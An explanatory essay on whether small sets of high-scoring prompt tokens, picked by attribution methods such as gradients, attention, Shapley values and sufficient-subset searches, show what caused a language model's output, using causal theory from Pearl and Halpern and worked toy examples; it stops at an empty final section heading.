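# Do small sets of important tokens show what caused a language model's output? The assumption and how to test it

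## Small token subsets and what they are taken to show

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Many methods for explaining such a model's output pick out a handful of words from a prompt of hundreds or thousands. People present these words as the basis of what the model wrote, and often conclude that they caused the output. That conclusion needs more support than the selected words alone provide.

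### From tokens to a probability

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show how a model computes probabilities for the next token, using the prompt "So long and thanks for" and, for simplicity, a vocabulary of four words. The network gives each word a score, called a logit: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The system then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the tokens after it.

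A system that always picks the most probable token will give the same answer to the same prompt each time. Most systems draw at random according to the probabilities, so a second run may come out differently. Explanation methods mostly sidestep this. They take the answer the model in fact produced, hold it fixed, and ask how probable the model made it given the input. For an answer of three tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ to a prompt x, the log-probability is a sum:

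log p(y₁y₂y₃ | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

Most explanations explain the log-probability of either the whole answer or one token in it. The log-probability is zero when the model assigns a probability of 1, and it falls as the probability shrinks. For example, a token with probability 0.44 has a log-probability of −0.82. Halving the probability always lowers the log-probability by 0.69.

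The choice of number matters more than it may seem. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token may receive credit for the last word, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because the French already written helps to predict what follows. If only the prompt may receive credit, it goes to "black". The model, the text and the scoring method are the same in both cases. In a test on 120 factual questions, Nguyen found that the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the credit for the next token, and the question received 25%. Nguyen concludes, rightly it seems, that such scores have no fixed meaning until somebody states which quantity they explain, what stays fixed and which tokens are eligible. Unless stated otherwise, the quantity from here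 on is the log-probability of the answer, and the eligible tokens are those of the prompt.

### A running example

Take this prompt:

> Maria Lind designed the Harbor Museum. She lives in Bergen and works in Oslo. The museum opened in 1912. In which city does the architect live? Answer in one word.

The architect and the museum are invented, so a model has to get the answer from the prompt rather than from training. Suppose it answers "Bergen" and, for simplicity, that every word is one token. We then delete one token at a time and record the probability of the same answer. All numbers in this example, here and later, are illustrative and were not measured on a real model.

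| Token deleted | Probability of "Bergen" | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | – |
| Bergen | 0.02 | 3.81 |
| lives | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| live | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| architect | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Oslo | 0.94 | −0.04 |

Three tokens stand out. If the model is given only those three, "lives Bergen live", and still answers "Bergen" with probability 0.84, it is natural to say that the answer depends on three words out of thirty.

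Researchers sometimes build prompts of this kind on purpose. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hide one sentence with a made-up password in a long passage about something else, then ask for the password. They do this so that they know beforehand which tokens should matter, which they wouldn't know for an ordinary prompt.

### How a few tokens get picked

An attribution score is a number meant to measure how much an input token contributed to a particular output. The right-hand column of the table shows one simple kind. A compact subset is a small set of input tokens presented as the basis of an output. There are four common ways to get one.

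The most direct way to choose a small subset is to score every token and keep the top few. The scores may come from deleting tokens, from the model's derivatives, or from its attention weights, the numbers the network uses to mix information between positions. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), for example, scores each token of a supplied text against each token of the answer and reports the highest scorers.

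A second way is to search for a sufficient subset, a set of tokens that yields the same output when all the others are withheld. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) masks input features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal least lowers the model's confidence in its decision. It then restores features, starting with the last one masked, until the model reaches the same decision.

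*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) also finds a small subset, by learning a mask. Each word gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the lower the weight, the more the word is blended with a blank filler token. The method adjusts the weights until a text classifier's score stays high while the total weight is low. The smallest set that keeps the score high would leave out further evidence for the same class, so the method adds a term that favors masks where the rest of the text no longer gets that classification.

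The last way is a sparse regression, a statistical fit that sets most of its coefficients to zero. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes random parts of a text many times, records the probability of the original answer each time, and fits a linear formula that predicts that probability from which parts were present. The coefficients are the scores. In one example, the text had 98 sentences and 32 random deletions were enough for the fit, which attributed the answer mainly to two sentences.

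One reason to look for a small set is that an explanation listing four hundred words explains little to anybody. Another is that Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the number of relevant sentences was often small, even in long texts. They called a sentence relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement at least twofold. This is real evidence, but only about sentences removed one at a time. It does not carry over to every small subset, because a search for the smallest sufficient set, or a penalty on size, favors a short list whether or not the model used a long one.

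### Who relies on them

Debugging is the most straightforward use. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, treats a high score on "cabinets" as a sign that the model matched the verb to the wrong noun, which suggests what to repair. Similarly, an engineer who finds an invented fact in a summary wants to know whether it traces back to the source document or to something the model had already written.

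Auditors ask about actions as well as sentences when the language model is part of an agent, a system in which the model calls tools, for example to cancel a flight booking. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) point out that an auditor could ask at least two questions about such a cancellation, why the agent cancelled and where it got the reservation number. The decision traces back to the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the number traces back to the customer's first request. They assembled 1,396 such audit questions. They are also more careful than most in stating that their traces describe the visible history of an action and do not attribute causes within the model's internal computation. The survey *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025) credits methods that alter input tokens with finding the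 tokens behind poisoned prompts and biased outputs.

A third group wants to know which retrieved facts a model used in its answer. Many chat systems fetch documents and place them in the prompt, and a reader may want to trace a figure in the answer back to its source. Xiao and colleagues work at the level of tokens because a user often needs to check a single number, year or name, and one sentence can hold several. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish passages that support a statement from passages that led the model to write it. A passage can support a statement without having influenced the model. A model can also misread a passage and write something false that nothing in the text supports, and a person fixing the error then needs to find the passage it misread.

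Other papers shorten the text a model reads. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, cut down the worked examples in a prompt that teaches models to turn programming requests into logical formulas. Across six models, they removed an average of 65.3% of the characters, ranging from 38% to 87% in individual runs, and the models still produced the same formulas. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used scores to prune the supplied text before asking a question again, which improved the answers. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) shortens reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its final answer and then reads as input.

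These uses do not all have the same requirements. Someone who shortens a prompt to save tokens only needs the output to stay right, regardless of what the model did with the long version. An auditor needs to know what happened in the original run, on the full text. These two aims are easy to confuse. Alfageeh and colleagues introduce their work with the question "which specific component of a prompt caused a given output", but they measure how far a prompt can shrink. They then infer from the result which components are indispensable and which are redundant. Their shortening result holds without that inference, which needs its own argument.

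### The inference in five premises

The short form of the argument is common. Attribution, according to Bau Lab's notes, "tells you what the model used"; the same notes warn further down that attribution is not causation. Written out in full, the step from a compact subset to a cause looks like this:

1. The scores that pick the subset track effects on the output.
2. A subset that preserves the answer alone contains what the model used on the full text.
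3. The tokens left out made no difference.
4. The result does not depend on how one withholds tokens.
5. The tokens picked are where the influence began, and not places it passed through.
6. *Conclusion:* the subset is the causally relevant input. Some change to these tokens would have changed the output, and the rest of the input did not matter.

The first premise links the scores to something observable. It holds trivially for single deletions in the table, since the score is the effect of a deletion. For a score computed from derivatives or attention weights, it is a claim about what would happen if the token were deleted. Cohen-Wang and colleagues base their evaluation on this premise, reasoning that removing high-scoring parts should change the answer more than removing low-scoring ones.

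The second premise links two different inputs. The model answered "Bergen" both to "lives Bergen live" and to the thirty-word prompt, and the premise is that whatever produced the answer in the first case also produced it in the second. Carter and colleagues state this openly. They say their subsets point to the information a model "uses to arrive at a decision", and that one can attribute the decision "unequivocally" to those subsets. Their claim covers a whole collection of separate subsets, gathered until what remains of the input no longer yields the decision, so someone who stops at the first subset has less evidence for such an attribution.

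The step from "these tokens mattered" to "only these tokens mattered" depends on premise three. Anyone who calls the deleted part of a prompt redundant is assuming premise three.

The fourth concerns how to withhold a token, which every method has to decide and readers rarely notice. Withholding "Oslo" can mean deleting it, leaving a blank in its place or writing another city there. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use deletion and note that they could have used a placeholder. In early work, Carter and colleagues mostly replaced a feature with its average value. They report roughly the same results when they drew the replacement from the data, but replacing the feature with zero changed the predictions more.

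As for the fifth, suppose the model first writes "Maria Lind is the architect, and she lives in Bergen" and only then gives its one-word answer. This second "Bergen" comes right before the answer and may well score highest, even though the model took it from the prompt. Liu and colleagues account for this by labeling the step where the basis of an action is first established separately from the later steps that carry it forward, whereas a plain list of top tokens has no such labels.

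Subsets chosen by top scores or regression coefficients rely mainly on the first premise, while those found by a search or a learned mask rely mainly on the second. All of them also need the other three premises, and any of the five can fail on its own.

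## What it means for a token to cause an output

The five premises depend on phrases such as "used" and "made no difference". These phrases have a definite meaning only once we specify how we edit the prompt and how we compare the outputs before and after the edit.

### Editing a prompt is an experiment

After training, a model's next-token probabilities are a fixed function of its input. An edit to the prompt is therefore a real intervention. If the probabilities change when the model runs on the edited text, the edit caused the change, because nothing else differs. Doctors can't make this comparison for a single patient, since a patient who took a drug can't go back and not take it. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, holds that an input literally causes a language model's output. If the system always picks the most probable token, running it on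 another prompt shows what it would have written had the user typed that prompt instead.

Random sampling complicates this a little. Suppose a model sampled "Bergen", and someone wants to know what it would have sampled without the word "lives" in the prompt. Beckers proposes running the edited prompt, several times if needed, and looking at the new distribution. Earlier work tied the two runs together so that the new output stays close to the old one. Beckers argues that this suits some purposes but not explanation, where the aim is to find small edits that lead to a very different output. *Heads or Tails* (2025) also counts the random numbers as inputs, which makes even sampled text a fixed function of its inputs. The log-probability of a fixed answer involves no sampling, so none of this affects it.

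*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that even a system that always picks the most likely token can produce different text on repeated runs, because of limited numerical precision. A very small effect should therefore count only if it exceeds the variation between reruns of the unedited prompt.

The causal claim is about the model, not the world. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) stress this distinction in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, where they treat an algorithm's inputs as the causes of its output. For example, the token "Bergen" can cause the answer "Bergen" whether or not any architect lives there. Few people would deny that the prompt as a whole causes the output. They disagree about how to test parts of the prompt, specifically which edit to make and which comparison to draw.

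### Compared with what?

Let x be the prompt, xᵢ the token at position i, and x′ᵢ something else that could stand there. The effect of xᵢ on the answer y, relative to the contrast x′ᵢ, is

effect = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x with x′ᵢ in place of xᵢ)

A positive effect means the original token made the answer more probable. The formula also covers deletion if "nothing" counts as a possible value. For a set of tokens, one replaces them all at once.

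Deleting the word "lives" from the prompt about Maria Lind lowered the probability of "Bergen" from 0.90 to 0.45, an effect of 0.69. Suppose that replacing it with "resides" gives 0.89, an effect of 0.01, and that replacing it with "studied" gives 0.15, an effect of 1.79, because the model now gives Oslo more probability. All three results are correct, because each compares "lives" with a different alternative. We therefore can't say whether "lives" mattered without specifying the alternative, a point that Janzing and colleagues make about inputs in general.

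Methods use very different contrasts. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces every token under study with an end-of-sequence marker, leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, and measures how far the score of a stored response falls. It then divides the total drop among the tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the token's position but allows any token in the vocabulary to fill it.

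Comparing inputs with an average over many alternatives can give different credit to two inputs that the function treats identically. Janzing and colleagues discuss a function that adds two inputs, each of which is either 1 or 2. Suppose both are 2 today, but the first input is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 10%. Compared with the average, the first input gets a credit of 0.1 and the second 0.9. Janzing and colleagues defend this result because the second input's unusual value made today's sum unusual. That is a sensible explanation of why the output differs from the typical output, but it would be a poor guide to what happens if someone deletes an input.

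The output also needs a contrast. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, follow philosophers who hold that every explanation compares a fact with a "foil", something that might have happened instead. If we delete "Answer in one word" from the Lind prompt, the model may well begin with "She lives in". The probability of "Bergen" as the first token then falls sharply, even though the model still names the same city. If the foil is "Oslo", the right quantity is log p(Bergen) − log p(Oslo), which the instruction may not affect at all. People often care about a property of the whole text, such as a politically progressive tone, rather than a single token. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) defines a prompt's effect on the probability of any such property.

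### But-for dependence

A standard legal test for whether A caused B is whether B would have happened but for A. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) states the test for variables, where X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and, for some other value of X, the outcome would not have occurred.

"Some other value" causes no problem when a variable has only two values, such as whether or not somebody dropped a match. But a token has tens of thousands of alternatives, and at many positions at least one of them would change the answer. For example, replacing "She" with "Nobody" turns the prompt into "Nobody lives in Bergen and works in Oslo". Taken literally, the test would then count "She" and most of the other words as causes of "Bergen". We can avoid this by choosing the alternative beforehand. From here on, each token has two values,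 present and removed, where "removed" means withheld in one stated way.

A token can have an effect without being a but-for cause. With "lives" deleted, "Bergen" still has a probability of 0.45, and if "Oslo" has 0.40, a system that picks the top token gives the same answer. Answers can also depend on tokens that carry no evidence for them. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports removing single tokens from reasoning problems, including tokens that a human solver wouldn't need. Some removals took accuracy from perfect to zero, and which tokens had this effect varied between nearly identical questions. The paper concludes that the models rely on superficial patterns, though some of the lost accuracy may instead come from the broken sentences that deletions create. In either case the answers depended on those tokens, so a token can be a but-for cause without giving the reader a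 reason for the answer.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The but-for test captures necessity only. Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, argues that necessity and sufficiency are two separate sides of causation and gives each a probability. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, state the definitions compactly. Let X = 1 mean that the candidate cause is present and Y = 1 that the outcome occurs, and let do(X = 0) mean that somebody sets X to 0 from outside. Then

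PN = P(Y = 0 under do(X = 0), given X = 1 and Y = 1)

PS = P(Y = 1 under do(X = 1), given X = 0 and Y = 0)

PNS = P(Y = 1 under do(X = 1), and Y = 0 under do(X = 0))

PN is the probability of necessity. It applies where cause and outcome both occurred, and it is the chance that the outcome would have failed without the cause. PS, the probability of sufficiency, applies where both are absent, and it is the chance that adding the cause would bring the outcome about. PNS is the chance that the outcome responds both ways. None of the three determines the others, but they satisfy

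PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) · PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) · PS

Pearl's example is a firing squad of two perfect marksmen, who both shoot if the court orders an execution. The probability of an order is one half. Suppose the prisoner is dead. The second marksman would have killed him even if the first had not fired, so PN for the first marksman's shot is 0. If the court had given no order but the first marksman had fired anyway, the prisoner would have died, so PS is 1. The formula then gives a PNS of one half.

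A match and the oxygen in a room show the opposite pattern. A fire needs both, so PN is 1 for each. But *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) shows that their sufficiency differs. PS for the match is roughly the probability that oxygen is present, which is close to 1, while PS for oxygen is roughly the probability that somebody strikes a match, which is small. This is why people name the match as the cause of the fire.

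These probabilities don't carry over to a prompt in an obvious way. In Pearl's examples they come from unobserved background facts, but a prompt has no hidden background. If a model always picks the top token, PN for a token in a given prompt is either 0 or 1, which makes it equivalent to the but-for test. PS is harder to apply because it concerns prompts that lack both the token and the answer, which excludes the given prompt. Someone has to choose a set of other prompts, and PS depends on that set just as the match's PS depends on how common oxygen is.

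Work on compact subsets mostly uses two simpler tests, sufficiency and necessity. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), which studies models that classify time series, defines both for a whole subset of the input. A subset is sufficient if it preserves the prediction on its own, and necessary if the prediction changes when the model receives only the rest of the input. The paper turns these tests into probabilities over many inputs. For one prompt and one contrast, each test gives a yes or no answer.

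### Actual causes

In the firing squad neither shot passes the but-for test, yet it would be odd to say that neither marksman caused the death. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of an "actual cause", meaning a cause of one particular event, that can deal with such cases. It has gone through several versions. The 2005 and 2015 versions both require that the cause and the outcome really occurred, and that the cause is minimal, so that no part of it would do on its own. They differ in how they repair the but-for test:

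- In the 2005 version, one may first set some other variables to values they did not actually have. In that altered situation, changing the candidate must change the outcome. With the candidate at its actual value, the outcome must occur, and must still occur if one undoes any part of the alteration.
- In the 2015 version, one may hold other variables fixed, but only at the values they actually had.

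Halpern compares the 2005 and 2015 versions using a forest fire. Lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down. Under the 2005 version, one may suppose that the arsonist dropped nothing. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. The 2015 version doesn't allow that supposition. Removing only the lightning or only the match leaves the fire burning, so only the two together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause". If the fire had needed both, each would be a but-for cause, and Halpern proves that every but-for cause is an actual cause under all versions. So only the 2015 version distinguishes the case where either is enough from the case where both are necessary. Halpern sees some merit in each version.

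The 2015 version is simple to apply to the tokens of a prompt, because editing one token leaves the others unchanged and there is no need to hold them fixed. An actual cause is then a set of tokens whose removal changes the answer, where removing only some of them does not. Under the 2005 version, if a prompt mentions the right city in five places and any one mention is enough to produce the answer, each mention is a cause by itself. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe an older way of grading such causes. A cause has responsibility 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables one must change before the outcome depends on it. In this example k is 4, so each mention has responsibility 1/5.

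Their main example shows a limit of testing inputs. A bank checks an applicant's credit only if the applicant is male and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her, and if her credit had been good, the bank would have rejected her without checking it. Neither change alone would have altered the decision, so neither her gender nor her credit is a but-for cause. The theory of actual causes gives the intuitive answer, that her gender was a cause, by adding a variable for the credit check and holding fixed that she did not fail one.

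A second bank could check credit first and reject women only afterwards. It would turn down exactly the same people, so no experiment with applications could distinguish the two banks, even though the second rejects Alice because of her credit. Similarly, if a prompt contains two sufficient grounds for a language model's answer, editing the prompt and observing the answer cannot show which one the network used, and finding out requires intervening inside the model.

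The best case for reading a compact subset causally comes from a tradition that defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) revives this view. Every token in a minimal sufficient subset seems to count as a cause under this definition, because the subset would not suffice without it. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of this test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition, and those conditions hold in all the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered.

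*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* distinguishes six meanings of "sufficient" and two of "necessary", which combine to give twelve definitions of a cause. For prompts, the most important difference is whether a set of tokens guarantees the answer whatever the other tokens are, or yields it only when the others are withheld in one particular way. The usual searches for a compact subset establish the second, weaker property.

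### Setting a token and seeing it

Text has strong regularities, so the presence of one token is evidence about others. This makes it easy to confuse what the model does when somebody sets a token to a certain value with what it does, on average, in texts where that token happens to occur. Pearl illustrates the difference with a garden sprinkler. If you see it on, you can infer that the season is probably dry, but you can't infer that if you turned it on yourself.

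Janzing and colleagues use a simple example to show how the confusion affects attribution scores. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ returns its first input, so the second has no effect on the output. Each input is 0 or 1, and the two are always equal in the data. In the case to be explained, both inputs are 1, and the task is to explain why the output is 1 when the average is ½.

To score the second input, an analyst keeps its value and fills in the first. If the analyst conditions on the second input being 1, the first must also be 1, because the two always agree. The output then rises from ½ to 1, so the ignored input appears to have raised it, and a fair split of the increase gives each input ¼. If the analyst instead intervenes, they draw the first input from its overall distribution, regardless of the second. The output then averages ½ with or without the second input, so the second input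 gets 0 and the first gets the whole ½.

The same can happen in a prompt. Suppose a model flags customer messages that contain "refund" and ignores the word "receipt", and the two words nearly always occur together. If someone blanks out "refund" and has another language model fill the gap from the surrounding text, that model will often restore "refund" because "receipt" is there. The score of "receipt" then reflects what the other model has learned about customer messages. Janzing and colleagues are right that one has to intervene to find what caused the output. But intervening feeds the model combinations that the data never contain, such as a 1 with a 0 in their example.

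*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accepts this calculation as an explanation of the algorithm, but reserves "causal" for methods that also include how the features affect one another in the world. These effects matter for a loan applicant whose new job would also raise her savings, but they matter less for a prompt, where changing one word doesn't change the others.

### Shapley values

The method in that last example is an instance of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Let N be the set of n tokens under study, and let v(S) be the model's output when the tokens in S are present and the other tokens under study are removed. The Shapley value of token i is

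φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all subsets S that leave out i. In words, one adds the tokens in random order and takes the average change that token i makes when its turn comes. The values of all tokens add up to v(N) − v(∅), the effect of removing everything at once. For two tokens the formula is short:

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

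The first bracket is the effect of token 1 when token 2 is absent, and the second is its effect when token 2 is present. Only the second concerns the prompt that the model received. Watson and colleagues note that v(S) measures how sufficient S is, so a Shapley value is an average gain in sufficiency. They also found that, on credit and spam data, the features with the highest Shapley values were less sufficient together than the best set of the same size, at every size from one to nine. Their method selects sets for sufficiency, so it was bound to do well, but the gap still shows that ranking features by Shapley value can't replace evaluating sets directly.

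### Three cases with two tokens

We assume a model that answers the following questions as a careful reader would. In each prompt, we study two tokens and leave the rest of the text in place. The value v(S) is 1 if the model gives its original answer and 0 if it gives any other, including "can't tell". An effect of 1 then means that the removal changes the answer.

| | Either token suffices | The answer needs both | Two negations cancel |
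|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | It was a dull, tedious film. Did the reviewer like it? | Ana had three apples and bought four more. How many does she have? | The door is never not locked. Is it locked now? |
| Answer | No | Seven | Yes |
| Tokens under study | dull, tedious | three, four | never, not |
| v with neither token | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| v with only one token | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v with both tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
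| Effect of removing one | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Minimal sufficient subsets | {dull} and {tedious} | {three, four} | the empty set and {never, not} |

The Shapley value of "dull" is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. For "three" it is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½, and for "never" it is ½(0 − 1) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.

In the film prompt, removing either adjective alone doesn't change the output, because the other is enough to produce it, so neither is a but-for cause. Each adjective is an actual cause under the 2005 version of the definition, with responsibility one half, but under the 2015 version only the pair together is an actual cause. In the apple prompt, all the definitions of a cause agree about both numbers.

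In the door prompt, removing either negation leaves "The door is never locked" or "The door is not locked". Both lead to the answer "No", so each negation is a but-for cause of "Yes". Removing both leaves "The door is locked", which restores the original answer, so the rest of the prompt is sufficient without either word. The pair {never, not} also counts as a minimal sufficient subset, since dropping either token changes the answer. A search that removes one token at a time would stop at this subset, while a search for the smallest sufficient subset would leave out both words.

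The Shapley values are the same for the film and apples prompts, and they are 0 for two words that each flip the answer when removed alone. The two tokens play the same role in each prompt, so any method that gives such tokens equal scores and makes the scores add up to the joint effect must give each token ½ in the first two prompts and 0 in the third. Single-removal effects don't add up to the joint effect: their sums are 0, 2 and 2, while the joint effects are 1, 1 and 0.

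Pearl gives an example with the same structure as the door. A gambler bets on a fair coin and wins if the bet matches the toss. Betting heads instead of tails doesn't change the average result. But if the gambler bet heads and won, tails would have lost, so PN is 1. Pearl adds that the averages would be the same if the bookmaker ignored the bet and paid out at random, but PN would then be 0. Similarly, a token with a Shapley value of zero may be one the model ignores or one whose removal would reverse the answer.

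The word "necessity" is ambiguous unless its definition is given. Watson and colleagues define it as the share of inputs with a given answer that contain the factor in question. If the four versions of the film prompt are equally likely, the necessity of "dull" for the answer "No" is ⅔, because three versions lead to "No" and two of those contain "dull". Pearl's PN for "dull" in the full prompt is 0, which is also correct under its own definition.

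### What a single subset can satisfy

Someone who says a small set of tokens caused an answer might mean that the model gives the same answer from those tokens alone, that removing the whole set changes the answer, or that removing any one of the tokens changes it.

| Subset | Yields the answer alone | Removing all of it changes the answer | Removing any one token changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
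| {dull} | yes | no | no |
| {dull, tedious} | yes | yes | no |
| {three, four} | yes | yes | yes |
| {never, not} | yes | no | yes |

Only the apple prompt has a subset that is sufficient, necessary and minimal. In the film prompt, a minimal sufficient subset contains only one of the two adjectives and isn't necessary, and the necessary set isn't minimal because it contains both. More generally, if a prompt contains two sufficient subsets that share no tokens, and adding tokens to a sufficient subset never changes the answer, then neither subset is necessary, because removing one leaves the other. In the door prompt, adding a token can change the answer, and the smallest sufficient subset leaves out both but-for causes.

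These patterns also occur outside invented examples. Watson and colleagues trained a small neural network to classify film reviews and tested every combination of words in some short inputs. The network wrongly classified "read book forget movie" as positive. The words "read", "forget" and "movie" were enough to produce that classification, and replacing any one of them reversed it, much as with the apples. The network classified "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative, and either "choose" or "even" alone was enough to produce that result. Yet replacing "better" or "paul" in the full text reversed the classification. Someone who reported the sufficient subset "choose" as the basis of the classification would therefore be wrong to conclude that the other words made no difference.

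Settling all of this for two tokens takes four runs of the model: one with both tokens, one with each alone, and one with neither. Each additional token doubles the number of runs. The thirty-word prompt about Maria Lind has more than a billion subsets, so every practical method tests a small fraction of them and estimates the results for the rest.

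## Whether high attribution scores predict measured effects

Someone who keeps the ten highest-scoring tokens of a long prompt has usually computed a score that takes less computation than removing each token and rerunning the model. They assume that the score reflects what removal would have done. This assumption is the first of the five premises and the easiest to test, because anyone can edit the high-scoring tokens and run the model again.

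### Scores from derivatives

Inside the network, a list of numbers called an embedding represents each token. Write eᵢ for the embedding of token i, and f for the log-probability of the answer as a function of all the embeddings. The gradient gᵢ = ∂f/∂eᵢ describes how fast f changes when one nudges the numbers in eᵢ. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all tokens at once. Two common scores are

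gradient norm = ‖gᵢ‖

gradient × input = gᵢ · eᵢ

Now suppose somebody replaces eᵢ with another embedding e′ᵢ. If f followed a straight line between the two, the effect would be

f(with eᵢ) − f(with e′ᵢ) ≈ gᵢ · (eᵢ − e′ᵢ)

When e′ᵢ is zero, the right-hand side is gradient × input. This score therefore predicts the effect of setting the embedding to zero, and the prediction is exact only if f is linear. The gradient norm is the fastest rate at which f can change for a small step in any direction. It doesn't predict the effect of any particular replacement, and it can't distinguish a token that favors the answer from one that counts against it.

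A gradient's prediction can be badly wrong when the model is confident. Suppose that only "Bergen" and "Oslo" are possible answers, and that the logit of "Bergen" is higher by 5, which gives it a probability of 0.993. If removing one token changes this lead from 5 to −5, the log-probability of "Bergen" falls by 5.0. But the slope of the log-probability at a lead of 5 is only 0.0067, so the gradient predicts a fall of 10 × 0.0067 = 0.067. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses a curve of the same shape to argue that gradients can miss real influence, and therefore adds second derivatives to its own score. A simpler partial remedy is to compute attribution scores for the lead itself, log p(Bergen) − log p(Oslo), which doesn't flatten out in this way.

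Another remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as all-zero embeddings, to the input. The scores of all tokens then add up to the difference in f between the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. However, the scores depend on the choice of baseline, and most points on the path don't correspond to any text.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) generalize the gradient norm in *Jacobian Scopes*. Their score is ‖vᵀJᵢ‖, where Jᵢ is the derivative of the network's final internal state with respect to eᵢ, and v is a direction in that state. If v is the direction that raises the logit of one word, the score is the gradient norm for that logit. In their Fisher Scope variant, v is the direction in which the whole distribution over next tokens changes fastest, which removes the need to choose a target word. They note that all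 their scores describe the network only near the given input.

### Scores from attention

A language model has many layers, each with several attention heads that move information between positions. At position i, a head gives every position j up to and including i a positive weight Aᵢⱼ, and these weights add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of Aᵢⱼvⱼ over all j, where vⱼ is a vector computed from the current state of position j. The simplest attention score for a token is the weight that the answer position gives it, averaged over all heads and layers.

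Attention weights require no extra computation, because the model already calculates them, but they don't measure a token's effect on the output. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4. Later layers may also not use what a head adds. And if the token were removed, the head would redistribute that token's weight over the other tokens, which might carry the same information.

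*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights in text classifiers correlated only weakly with the effects of removing words, and that the weights could often be rearranged drastically with little change in the prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that changing a trained model's attention weights one example at a time does not show that the model could have learned those other weights, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation. Most of the models in this dispute were older and much smaller than current language models. One can test the first premise without settling the dispute, by comparing attention scores with measured effects.

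More elaborate scores follow information through all the layers. Attention rollout averages the heads in each layer ℓ into one table of weights A_ℓ and mixes it equally with the identity matrix I, because each position also carries its own state forward:

W_ℓ = ½(A_ℓ + I)

rollout score of token s for answer position t = entry (t, s) of W_L ⋯ W₂W₁

This product is the sum over all routes from the token to the answer, where each route's value is its link weights multiplied together. Attention flow treats the same weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from the token to the answer.

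*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) shows why adding up routes favors early tokens. In a model with 28 layers, there are 28 routes to the answer from the token just before it and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. If every link were equally strong, a token's attention flow would grow in proportion to its distance from the answer, whatever the token was. The paper's method, also called RIFT, scores a token by its single best route. A link's resistance is 1 divided by its weight, a route's resistance is the sum of its links' resistances, and the token's score is 1 divided by the lowest route resistance.

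For example, suppose a late token near the question reaches the answer by one route, with link weights of 0.5 and 0.1, and an early token reaches it by fifty routes, each with link weights of 0.4 and 0.008. Rollout gives the late token 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the early token 50 × 0.4 × 0.008 = 0.16. RIFT gives the late token 1/(2 + 10) = 0.083 and the early token 1/(2.5 + 125) = 0.008, reversing their order. To explain why the best route should matter more, Jin and colleagues offer only the hypothesis that content travels through a few strong connections.

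### Scores fitted to actual removals

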